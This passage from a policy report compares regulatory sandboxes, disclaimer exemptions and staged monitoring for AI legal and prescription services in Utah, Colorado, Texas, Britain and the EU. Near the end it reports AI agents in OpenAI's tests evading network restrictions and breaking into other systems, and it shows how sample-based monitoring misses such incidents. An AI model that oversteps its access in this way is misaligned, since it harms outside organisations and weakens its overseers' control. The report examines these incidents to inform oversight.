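- A false citation is unusually easy to detect, because anyone can look it up. A missed defense or a wrong deadline leaves no such trace.
- People who take bad advice and never go to court do not appear at all. Nor do those who sign a bad contract or move out when they could have stayed.

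The database also leaves out uses of AI that went well. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen "better pleadings" and more informed responses from people without lawyers. She has also seen a brief that seemed sensible until she found that the cases it cited did not exist. Most evictions, divorces and debt cases are in state courts, which the federal studies do not cover.

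Open release has still produced a larger public record of one kind of AI error than Utah's Sandbox has, because the Sandbox never published separate figures on complaints about software.

### DoNotPay

Under open release, the law is supposed to correct a bad service after it reaches the public. The clearest example of a regulator doing this is the case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer".

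In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of deceptive advertising. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not retained lawyers to check it. DoNotPay settled, and the final order in early 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

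The order came more than a year after the last of those sales, whereas a sandbox regulator could have asked for the missing tests before the first sale. The agency had to show only that the advertising was misleading, so the case did not establish how many subscribers lost money or a legal right. The deception charge also depended on the company's exaggerated claims, so it would have been much harder to bring against a company that gave equally bad advice but told everyone that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

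The Utah committee's working group on AI lists two private suits against the company. A law firm, MillerKing, brought one, which the court dismissed for lack of standing because the firm had not shown an injury of its own. A customer, Jonathan Faridian, brought the other in California.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI over legal work by ChatGPT. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practicing law without a license and abusing the legal process. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

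*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the following allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he said the release she had signed prevented that. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and the reply said that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits. One filing contained an invented citation.

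OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. It calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and argues that a system that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon answers that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for how it trained its product. It also notes that OpenAI itself described AI agents that broke into another company's systems as "hyperfocused" on their goal. A product can be useful without intending anything, so OpenAI's two positions conflict less than Kalish suggests. But the argument about intent does not settle whether a company that sells individual legal advice needs a license.

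Even a ruling on that question may have limited reach, because Nippon sued under an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. Illinois's 1917 law against corporations providing legal services looks like the obvious one to use. The case was still pending in October 2026, and there is no sign of a ruling since.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the alleged failure was a design problem, because ChatGPT validated the distrust of a user who already felt misled. False information also had little to do with it. If Nippon's account is right, the user's lawyer had given her correct advice and the chatbot persuaded her to reject it. A warning that AI can make mistakes would probably not have helped, because she trusted the chatbot for agreeing with her. A tester posing as an angry client might have found this behavior before launch.

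### Whether harmed users can sue

Of the three private suits, only Faridian's came from a customer. Nippon was the ChatGPT user's opponent in a dispute, and MillerKing was a law firm. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but users have obvious reasons not to sue.

Suppose the tenant chatbot gives a woman a wrong deadline and she loses a $1,500 deposit. To sue over the advice, she would first have to discover that the deadline was wrong. She would then have to show that she would have recovered the deposit with correct advice, which means arguing the original case as part of the new one. Utah lawyers charge $250 an hour, so six hours of work would cost as much as she lost.

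Many users could share the cost of suing through a class action, but that works best when a company has misled everyone in the same way, and bad legal advice does different damage in each case. Pera told the Utah committee that many AI tools also ask users to waive the company's liability. Some of these waivers may violate state consumer protection law, according to Pera, but a user would need a lawyer to find out whether theirs does.

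Lawsuits are a weak check on small losses spread across many people. They work better for businesses with large claims, so the first judgments on AI legal advice may protect chatbot users' opponents rather than the users.

### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

In September 2025, Colorado became the first state to adopt a general policy of not prosecuting certain legal technology. Its Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the UPL rules, first considered changing the definition of legal practice. The planners found it hard to write a definition that left room for innovation and still protected consumers, so they chose a three-year non-prosecution policy instead.

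A provider does not apply. The office will leave it alone if it meets these conditions:

- A lawyer supervises the service or oversees its quality.
- The provider takes reasonable steps to reduce wrong answers.
- It says clearly that it is not a licensed lawyer, and explains how it handles private information.
- Users acknowledge what the service is and what its limits are.
- There is no evidence that the provider has misled or harmed consumers.

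The policy excludes matters that involve incarceration or juvenile detention, safety, or custody decisions. The tenant chatbot would probably qualify if a lawyer oversaw its quality. These conditions resemble those of the moderate level of Utah's Sandbox, but nobody in Colorado verifies them in advance.

The policy's protection is limited because it does not change the law or stop a private lawsuit, and the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel can withdraw it. In a September notice, *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026), the office still warns that such services could be engaged in unauthorized practice. It lists harm or potential harm to consumers among the factors it weighs before prosecuting, which is at least a more sensible basis for enforcement than complaints from competitors.

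In their guide, Bednarz and colleagues explain that a policy like Colorado's gives up a sandbox's data and individual oversight in exchange for reach and simplicity. Jessica Bednarz helped to develop Colorado's policy and co-wrote the evaluation of Utah's Sandbox, so she knows both well but is not neutral about either. Bednarz and colleagues call non-prosecution a "learning ground" but acknowledge that the observation is passive and relies on complaints, independent research and whatever providers choose to share. When the three years end in 2028, the office may not know how many companies relied on its policy or how their users fared.

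The guide also argues that regulators should treat purpose-built legal tools more favorably than general chatbots, because purpose-built tools often have a narrow scope and oversight from lawyers. That is plausible, but DoNotPay was a purpose-built legal tool. The useful distinction is whether someone has tested the service, which can't be determined from its label.

### Texas and the one-sentence condition

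Under a Texas statute, selling or publishing legal software is not the practice of law, and no lawyer has to be involved, if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney".

The Texas legislature passed this law in 1999, although the Utah working group describes it as recent. A federal court had barred the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in standard forms. Legislators were not then considering software that could answer almost any legal question, and it is not certain that courts will treat a chatbot's advice in the same way as form-filling software.

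Texas has thus had a disclaimer-based exemption for more than 25 years, but the statute does not require sellers to report anything, so there is no official count of users or mistakes. With that data, Texas would probably be the best place to learn whether such an exemption is safe. The absence of a public disaster is some evidence of safety, similar to Utah's nine complaints, but Utah's complaints can be compared with the number of services provided, and Texas has no such figure.

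### Utah's draft exemption and SixFifty

In August 2026 the working group on AI recommended that Utah follow a similar course. Its draft rule would permit legal services through technology, including AI, if users get three conspicuous notices:

- The tool is not an attorney and does not provide the same advice or service as one.
- Using it creates no attorney-client privilege, so what the user types is not confidential and could become evidence.
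- It can make mistakes and does not replace advice from a licensed person.

The group left open whether to require a lawyer's involvement, as Colorado does, or not, as in Texas. This choice matters more than the wording of the notices. Without that requirement, the tenant chatbot could open to every tenant in Utah as soon as it was ready, whereas the Sandbox would have required a review by two lawyers and an audit.

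SixFifty, the early applicant that now works outside the Sandbox, already gives users almost exactly the warnings the draft rule would require. It tells them that its service is not legal advice, that AI can make mistakes and does not replace a lawyer, and that no privilege exists. The rule would give SixFifty legal certainty and hardly change its product. The working group notes that critics find such disclaimers unconvincing when a tool applies the law to a user's facts or drafts her documents, because the company is then doing what it denies doing.

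The privilege warning is probably the most useful of the three, but the law behind it is unsettled. A federal court in New York held that conversations with the chatbot Claude were not privileged, while one in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's use of ChatGPT as part of her own thinking about her case. The warning would therefore describe the safer assumption, which is that these conversations are not protected.

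Utah law currently lets a person harmed by the unauthorized practice of law sue over it. The draft preserves consumers' other remedies, but if the rule permits a service, its users would probably lose that claim and have to rely on consumer protection or product liability law. The group was not asked to study the surge in AI-assisted filings by people without lawyers, though it is some of the most relevant evidence on what unsupervised chatbots do.

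None of this is in force. The committee's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) for March record that the justices seemed interested in an exemption for AI and open to disclaimers. In April, according to that month's minutes, the group considered a standing order, which the court could amend quickly, but chose a formal rule, partly so that the public could comment. In its February interim report, the committee had promised final recommendations in summer or fall 2026, but by early December there was no sign of a final report or a decision by the court.

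### What a disclaimer replaces

The routes differ most in what a regulator can find out and how it can act:

| Route | Check before launch | What the regulator learns about harm | How a bad service stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | None, since the service may not open | Occasional reports, many from lawyers | Prosecution or a court order |
| Open release | Whatever the company decides to do | Bad filings that judges notice, and lawsuits | A lawsuit or a consumer protection case |
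| Colorado's policy | The provider's own quality control | Complaints, and data that providers volunteer | The office can prosecute |
| Texas statute | One notice | Nothing routinely | A lawsuit or a consumer protection case |
| Utah's draft rule | Three notices | Nothing routinely | A lawsuit or a consumer protection case |
| Utah's Sandbox, for software without a lawyer | Review by two lawyers | A record of every service, complaints, and an audit of 20 files | The innovation committee can suspend it |

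No provider ever tested the rules in the last row. In practice, the comparison is between an exemption that would cover many services and a trial that included no software of this kind.

That is a large part of the case for an exemption. Unlike the Sandbox, a rule about notices costs almost nothing to run and covers every provider at once, including the legal aid groups most afraid of the present law. It also adds less risk than it seems to, because people already use general chatbots for legal problems. If the exemption leads a tenant to use a carefully built housing tool instead, she may be safer. And a plain warning gives a service no official approval to use in its marketing, as companies in Utah and Ontario did.

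However, a notice does not make an answer more accurate, and it protects only users who read it and can get help elsewhere. Advice to consult a lawyer is no use to a tenant who cannot afford one, and she will probably follow the chatbot's instructions because she has no other help. The notice may help the company more than it helps her, since the company can cite it in its defense if she complains that she was misled.

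The draft rule's exemption would also remove the regulator's main way to persuade companies to accept supervision. A company joins a sandbox to get permission it would otherwise lack. If showing three sentences on a screen were enough to be allowed to operate, a software provider would have no legal reason to hand over its records, pay for audits or let anyone stop its service. Rare enforcement had already weakened that incentive in Utah.

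Utah could keep some of the benefit by adding modest conditions, such as a public register of exempt tools and a duty to report known serious errors. It could also test the tools itself with invented cases. Once a chatbot is open to the public, this would not require the company's permission or a sandbox.

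## How newer AI sandboxes stage and monitor a service

The legal sandboxes were open to many kinds of business but attracted almost no independent AI services. Several governments have since set up sandboxes specifically for AI. In one of Utah's, software decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions, with a doctor checking every decision at first. Utah seems to be the only one of these governments that has published results from real users. Britain, the EU and Texas have mostly published rules and plans.

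### Utah's AI office

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. A company in any industry can ask the AI office for a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract in which the state waives specified rules for that company and monitors what it does.

The AI office has the technical staff that the two-person legal Sandbox lacked. According to the AI working group's draft, which the Utah Supreme Court posted, the office has five employees, at least one with expertise in machine learning and mathematics. It also brings in outside experts as projects need them. For example, it worked with therapists before it approved an AI therapy app.

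The group's August 2026 count of only three entities regulated by the office since May 2024 is out of date. Two early agreements were with ElizaChat and Dentacor (Deseret News, 2026). Dentacor is testing whether dental hygienists can make some diagnoses without a dentist when an AI tool that reads X-rays agrees with them (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Doctronic and Legion, which renew prescriptions, came next. In October the state approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). They include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and outside evaluators will take part, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

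Many more companies want to join. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, the office asked for help with about 40 new proposals. Five people could watch three companies closely, but they will find it much harder to do the same for 20.

The demand contrasts with the legal Sandbox, which authorized only one service that planned to work without a lawyer. Software companies probably have more reason to seek a waiver for prescribing because they cannot easily get around the rules. Pharmacists will not dispense the drugs without a valid prescription, whereas a company can open a legal chatbot to the public without a waiver.

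However, Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on the FDA not intervening as well as on the state's permission.

### The prescription agreement

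Doctronic is a health technology company founded in 2023. By its own count, its AI health assistant had handled more than 14 million chats before the company applied for its Utah pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the pilot's terms. Although titled a draft, it carries signatures from October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the company may request one extension of up to 12 more.

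During that time, the state's licensing division will not penalize Doctronic for unlicensed practice or for breaking certain telehealth rules, as long as it only renews prescriptions and keeps to the terms. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient learns that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data, and how to complain to the AI office. She has to acknowledge this before going further.
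2. An outside service verifies her identity, and she uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label.
3. The software compares the photo with Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
4. The software asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working.
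5. If everything fits the medical guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from AI.

The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a prescription for a controlled substance. It may renew prescriptions only for the roughly 190 drugs on an attached list. Anyone can check whether a drug is on the list, which makes the limit much easier to enforce than a rule limiting a legal chatbot to evictions.

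The agreement also addresses a problem seen in both Utah's and Ontario's legal sandboxes, where companies used official permission to advertise themselves. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in its publicity without the office's written approval.

### How the software earns more freedom

Both prescription pilots widen the software's freedom in three steps. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the conditions for Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants:

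| Stage | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | A doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | The same, and the doctor must agree in more than 98% of cases |
| Next 1,000 | A doctor checks every renewal afterwards | The same, with agreement above 99% |
| After that | Doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Doctors check a random sample each month |

Doctronic's numbers refer to patients and Legion's to requests. News reports differ on the details. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would make the first stage much longer than the agreement requires.

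This fixes one of the legal Sandbox's worst weaknesses for software, having no limit on the number of clients before the first audit. Doctronic must complete the first stage before it can send a 251st patient's renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's check.

The reviews also cover enough cases to estimate the rate of serious mistakes more precisely than the legal Sandbox's usual audit. If doctors found none in the first 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. If they found none in 1,250 cases, the limit would be about 0.24%, compared with 14% for the legal audit.

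The third stage is weaker. Suppose the software approves 1,000 renewals a month and 30 of them are unsafe. Doctors who check 50 to 100 of the renewals would expect to see one to three unsafe ones. After a few months they would know something was wrong, but they would not have reviewed most of the unsafe renewals.

Legion's agreement includes a published pass mark, which the legal Sandbox's rules never did. The company fails the first stage if doctors disagree with the software five times in 250 requests. For Doctronic, the office listed what it would measure, including the approval rate and how often doctors agreed, but the agreement sets no threshold for any of these measures. State officials told the medical board only that the software must show "consistent safety" before it can move on.

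Doctors disagree with each other, so a pass mark based on agreement can fail good software. The AI office reported in its slides that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed among themselves. If two careful doctors would agree on only 95% of renewals, equally careful software would fail a 98% test. A company under that test would also want reviewers who rarely object. The reviewers therefore need to be independent, and some should judge the case before they see the software's decision.

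Neither pilot deals fully with updates. Doctronic proposes to change its guidelines and safety settings regularly and to use clinical results to train the AI. The agreement doesn't require the company to return to the first stage after a major change, so the version that later works alone may be quite different from the one the first 250 patients used.

### The first results

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had notified it of a serious safety incident. The office had received two monthly reports by then. When doctors and the software disagreed, the company rated the danger as none, minor, or minor to moderate. A third party had tried to make the software misbehave and found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards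 made harm to typical users much less likely. The legal Sandbox apparently never ordered such a test.

The state published results from the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main figures:

- The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations and otherwise asked for more information.
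- A second doctor looked at the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.
- The software declined to renew in the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and considered the rest too cautious.

If the 69% covers all the declined cases, the first doctor agreed with the software about 85% of the time overall. In most of the disagreements, the software was more cautious than the doctor. That is the safer kind of error, though a patient who runs out of blood pressure medicine can also be harmed.

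Both the 91% and the 97% are below the 98% that Legion has to exceed. The 97% is also generous, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. For about three in 100 renewals the software recommended, neither doctor was ready to approve on the information available. In the third stage, most of those patients would get their medicine without either doctor seeing the case. The figures do not show whether any of them would have been harmed.

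These results have other limits. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the office has since started an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each case on information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, they might never know about it.

The evidence is still better than anything the legal Sandbox published about software. At this stage, a doctor recorded a judgment on every case before the prescription went to the pharmacy, so the state could calculate how often the software's decisions were acceptable without waiting for complaints. A legal trial could do the same by having a lawyer approve the chatbot's first 250 court papers and record every correction.

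The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, either because fewer than 250 patients had used the service or because the state was not ready to let it advance. With such careful staging, a 12-month agreement may expire before the software works alone.

The AI office wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and quick answers. It has postponed most measures of benefit until later stages, when safety is clearer. That order makes sense, but the agreement does not provide for a comparison group in those stages either. The office admitted in May that it could not describe the service's safety and effectiveness with confidence, partly because it did not know what kind of patients chose to use it. It expects its monitoring to fill this gap, but that is doubtful without a comparison group.

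### Objections from doctors

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service had launched. They argued that each renewal needs a new clinical judgment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also noted that the board is only advisory, and objected that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

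National groups had similar concerns. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. At the board's June meeting, representatives of the national federation of medical boards said their guidance covers AI only as a tool that assists a provider, not autonomous use, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). One board member observed that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to.

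The AI office accepted several of the doctors' points, although doctors, like lawyers, have a financial interest in keeping work that only they may do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs from the list. For blood thinners, the office wanted the software to ask about bleeding, declining neurological function and planned operations before each renewal, and it wanted patients to see a doctor regularly. It also wanted stricter rules for steroids and one diuretic. By the time the office presented its slides to the board, one drug had come off the list.

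Experts had checked the list before launch but had either missed or accepted the risks that other doctors later noticed. Those doctors could object to particular drugs because the office had published the list.

The hardest medical question was whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient received, but not her latest kidney test results or whether a hospital told her to stop taking one of the drugs. The office considered three options: require the full record or a free video visit with a doctor, recommend them and document why patients decline, or change nothing. It chose the second, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people the service might help most.

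The AI office's other main argument was that ordinary renewals are also often made without a full record. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from their own files, and clinics approve many requests from a queue with little individual review. The Utah Supreme Court had asked its legal regulator for the same kind of comparison. The AI office made the comparison openly and also gave the main objection to it, that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor can see and talk to the patient, and that records matter most for long-term illness.

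However, one step in the reasoning is weak. The office argued that a full record would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but later in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent test results for blood thinners and the diuretic, which were still on the list.

The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied all liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, even though patients were supposed to keep every legal remedy under the agreement. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals, and later told the board that the company's terms were changing. Dealing with this took until four months after the launch, which suggests that regulators should read a company's user terms before users have to accept them.

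### Complaints and incident reports

Utah's legal Sandbox relied mainly on complaints, but Doctronic must report much more. Each month it sends the AI office the number of renewals approved and declined, how often doctors agreed, information on complaints, and a random selection of redacted conversations. If it learns that a renewal led to a bad health outcome, it must report that too, whether or not the patient complains.

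Utah has a regulatory sandbox for businesses of all kinds, separate from both the AI office and the court's program, with a tougher rule on reporting harm. The statute, in the January 2025 version reproduced by FindLaw, requires a company to notify the state of any incident that harms a consumer's health, safety or finances. The state can immediately remove a company that fails to do so.

Suppose the tenant chatbot has been giving the wrong deadline for two weeks, and an engineer discovers the error. If the regulator relied only on complaints, it would find out only if a tenant realized what had happened and knew where to write. A duty to report would require the company to disclose the error once it knew that tenants had lost cases because of it. This duty is especially useful for software because the company can use its logs to identify everyone who received the wrong date, and some of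 those tenants may still have time to act.

The duty has gaps. The statute covers incidents that result in harm, so a company could leave out an error it caught before anyone was hurt. It also sets no deadline for the notice. The largest gap is that a company can report only what it knows, and the threat of removal gives it a reason not to look closely for problems. A patient who has a bad reaction will probably go to a hospital, and Doctronic may never hear about it. Incident reports work best alongside checks that do not depend on the company, such as a regulator's own tests or court and hospital records.

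Under the agreement, the AI office or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its protection. This is much faster than the legal Sandbox's sequence of blue, yellow and orange warnings. But the agreement doesn't require the office to act on any particular result. The office's refusal to suspend the pilot in April shows how much depends on the judgment of officials who also want the program to succeed.

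### After the pilot

Utah's general sandbox statute partly addresses the lack of an exit in the legal sandboxes. The agency responsible for the waived rule receives the company's reports halfway through the first year and again when the company leaves the sandbox. Each time, the agency has 30 days to recommend in writing any change to the law. It does not have to recommend one, but it cannot put off the question for years, as Ontario has done.

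The AI office has no such route for Doctronic yet. The first 12 months of the agreement ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running in December, so the office presumably extended it.

The same article describes a draft bill that the office posted on November 24 for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, AI that acts before a clinician has reviewed its decision could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. Whoever controls the system could be sued for malpractice, as a doctor can, and no agreement could waive that liability. Even a service that had done well would have only a temporary agreement, with no permanent license available.

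The draft also usefully defines "meaningful review" as a licensed professional judging the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the power to change it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or checking too many cases to think about each one would not count. By this standard, the second and third stages of Doctronic's pilot involve no meaningful review. The legal Sandbox could have used such a definition for the lawyer's checks at its moderate level.

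### Britain's AI Growth Lab

The British government chose legal services as the first sector for its AI Growth Lab, which it calls an "advisory sandbox". Four regulators take part, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the office that enforces data protection law. The lab planned to take 10 to 12 participants for up to nine months. Applications closed in September 2026, and by early December there was no sign of a participant list or results.

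Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government’s first AI Growth Lab* gives the government's examples of how companies could use the lab. A firm that handles home sales might test a tool that flags problems in the documents, and work out how to explain to users why it flagged some issues and not others. A large law firm might ask all the relevant regulators together, instead of one at a time, what it must do before training AI on its clients' files.

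The government cited Garfield.AI, the law firm that English regulators have already authorized, as an example of a business model that fits the existing rules. Some companies may be avoiding things that are already legal, and advice is an inexpensive way to find that out. Companies in most American states have nowhere comparable to ask for it.

But the lab waives no rules, and taking part does not count as approval, so a service that was illegal before it joined is still illegal. The lab therefore cannot produce evidence about what would happen if a forbidden service became legal, which is the main purpose of a supervised trial. It also grants no special permission that could be revoked if a test goes badly, so regulators would have to rely on the powers they already have over any company.

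This matters less in England than it would in Utah, because the tenant chatbot could advise tenants there without a waiver, and the licensing rules would apply only when it began to conduct a case. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, promised to consider after the tests whether any rules should change. Its conclusions will be more useful if participants have to publish how often their tools were wrong, but the announcement did not require this.

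### The EU and Texas

Under the EU's AI Act, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox, which it may share with other countries. An amendment postponed the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. Spain started early with a pilot that selected 12 systems in 2025. The Spanish authorities have drawn on the pilot to write guides that help companies comply with the Act, but the guides do not show how users fared.

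In these sandboxes, a company agrees on a plan with the authorities and gets advice as it develops its system. If it follows both in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it under the Act for breaking the rules, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. The authorities can suspend the tests if they find a serious risk that cannot be reduced. At the end, the company receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance, which is more than Utah's court has promised its participants.

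The Act also has rules for testing high-risk AI on real people outside a sandbox. These are stricter in some ways than anything in Utah:

- The authorities must approve the plan, and the test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more.
- People must give informed consent and can leave at any time.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard what the AI decides.
- The company must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days at most, and fix the problem or stop the test.

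The third condition would be hard to meet in legal help. A landlord's lawyer can use a damaging admission as soon as the tenant files it, and if a chatbot misses a defense, a court may not reopen the case. A trial could meet the condition by having a lawyer check each document before the tenant files it, as doctors did in Doctronic's first stage.

However, these testing rules would probably not apply to the tenant chatbot. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that advises the people who appear before them. A company could offer the chatbot without this kind of test, although national laws on who may give legal advice might still prevent this.

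Texas law has provided for an AI sandbox since January 2026. Tests can last up to 36 months, with quarterly reports to the state, but no results appear to have been published so far.

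## Whether supervised trials can work for advanced AI

Utah's prescription pilots cover software that does one narrow job while doctors check its decisions. A regulator could supervise the tenant chatbot in much the same way. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is much harder to supervise this way because millions of people use it for almost anything and its developer updates it often.

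### Seven conditions

The record of the legal sandboxes suggests that regulators can learn from a supervised trial, and contain the harm it does, only under these conditions:

- The services that matter most take part.
- Someone who will report harm can see it.
- The harm stays small, and someone can undo it.
- The service stays the same long enough for people to judge it.
- Researchers can compare its users with people who got different help or none.
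- The regulator can check the service and stop it.
- The results lead to a decision.

A trial that fails one condition cannot make up for it by doing well on the others. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a similar rule for testing AI that controls software or machines: a claim that a system is ready for use is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. For example, Utah's regulator had a record of every service, but without a comparison group it could not tell whether clients benefited. The trial can still support the more modest claim that few clients complained.

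### Who takes part

The tenant chatbot's maker has little reason to enter a trial if it can operate without one. A court could still attract the maker by offering to link to the chatbot from its self-help website or to share data on how users' cases ended.

Entry is easier for frontier models in one respect, because a government can watch a handful of companies more easily than hundreds of legal startups. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as three American developers with a clear lead.

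But users can get a similar model elsewhere. A national regulator has little power over a Chinese rival, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on new models could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing ones. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy.

Bad advice from an unsupervised legal service does not endanger the tenants in a supervised trial. But if an AI model can break into computer networks, a single unsupervised copy could do the damage the trial is meant to prevent.

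### Who sees the harm

For the tenant chatbot, court records would provide much of the evidence that complaints did not in Utah. They also show what happened to the landlord, who never agreed to take part in the trial.

No such record exists for a frontier model, which may also harm people who have never used it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in these tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

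These agents had no customers yet, so limiting the number of first users would not have protected Hugging Face. Supervision of a frontier model has to begin while the company is still developing it.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. If each of the first three appeared in only one transcript, a random check of 20,000 transcripts would have missed all three more than 60% of the time.

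### How many uses a trial needs

Suppose a service causes a certain serious harm at random, once in 100,000 uses. The chance that *n* uses all pass without it is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the regulator needs a trial so long that this chance falls to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000

If the regulator monitors 300,000 uses and finds no harm, it can be fairly confident that the true rate of harm is below one in 100,000. It would learn very little from a trial of 10,000 uses, because a service with that rate of harm would cause none in about 90% of such trials.

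At its average pace up to January 2024, Utah's Sandbox would have needed about 13 years to deliver 300,000 services. A frontier model with 100 million uses a day would reach that number in about four minutes. But the formula applies only to uses that someone monitors well enough to notice harm. If the monitors miss nine in ten cases of harm, the trial needs 3 million uses.

The same trial result also provides less assurance for a bigger service. If the tenant chatbot serves 5,000 people a year, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses will happen about once in 20 years, and a regulator can reasonably ignore it. At the same rate, a service used 100 million times a day would cause 1,000 cases a day.

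The calculation assumes that later users will resemble those in the trial. This is roughly true of tenants, if the regulator admits them without selecting among them. But a frontier model's first users will be carefully chosen and will not include criminals, so the model could have a clean record in the trial and help with many attacks afterwards.

A trial like this also reveals a harm only if the harm happens. If the rate is one in 100,000, 300,000 uses will cause about three cases. That may be acceptable if the harm is a lost deposit, but not if it is an attack on a power grid. For the worst harms, regulators need evidence from isolated tests with invented tasks before the public gets access. The events at OpenAI show that isolation can fail too.

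### Limiting and undoing harm

The regulator can cap the number of tenants in the trial and have a lawyer approve every paper before a tenant files it. Although the company can repay a lost deposit, it cannot easily give someone her home back, so the check has to come before an eviction. More generally, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control irreversible decisions only if they can step in before the consequences become permanent.

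A frontier developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back code or instructions the model has already produced. If it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies either.

### Behavior that changes

The chatbot company could keep one version for the whole trial, or rerun a fixed set of eviction cases after each update and go back to an earlier stage if the answers got worse. A frontier developer can do the same for particular skills, but nobody can write a set of cases that covers everything people will ask of a general-purpose model.

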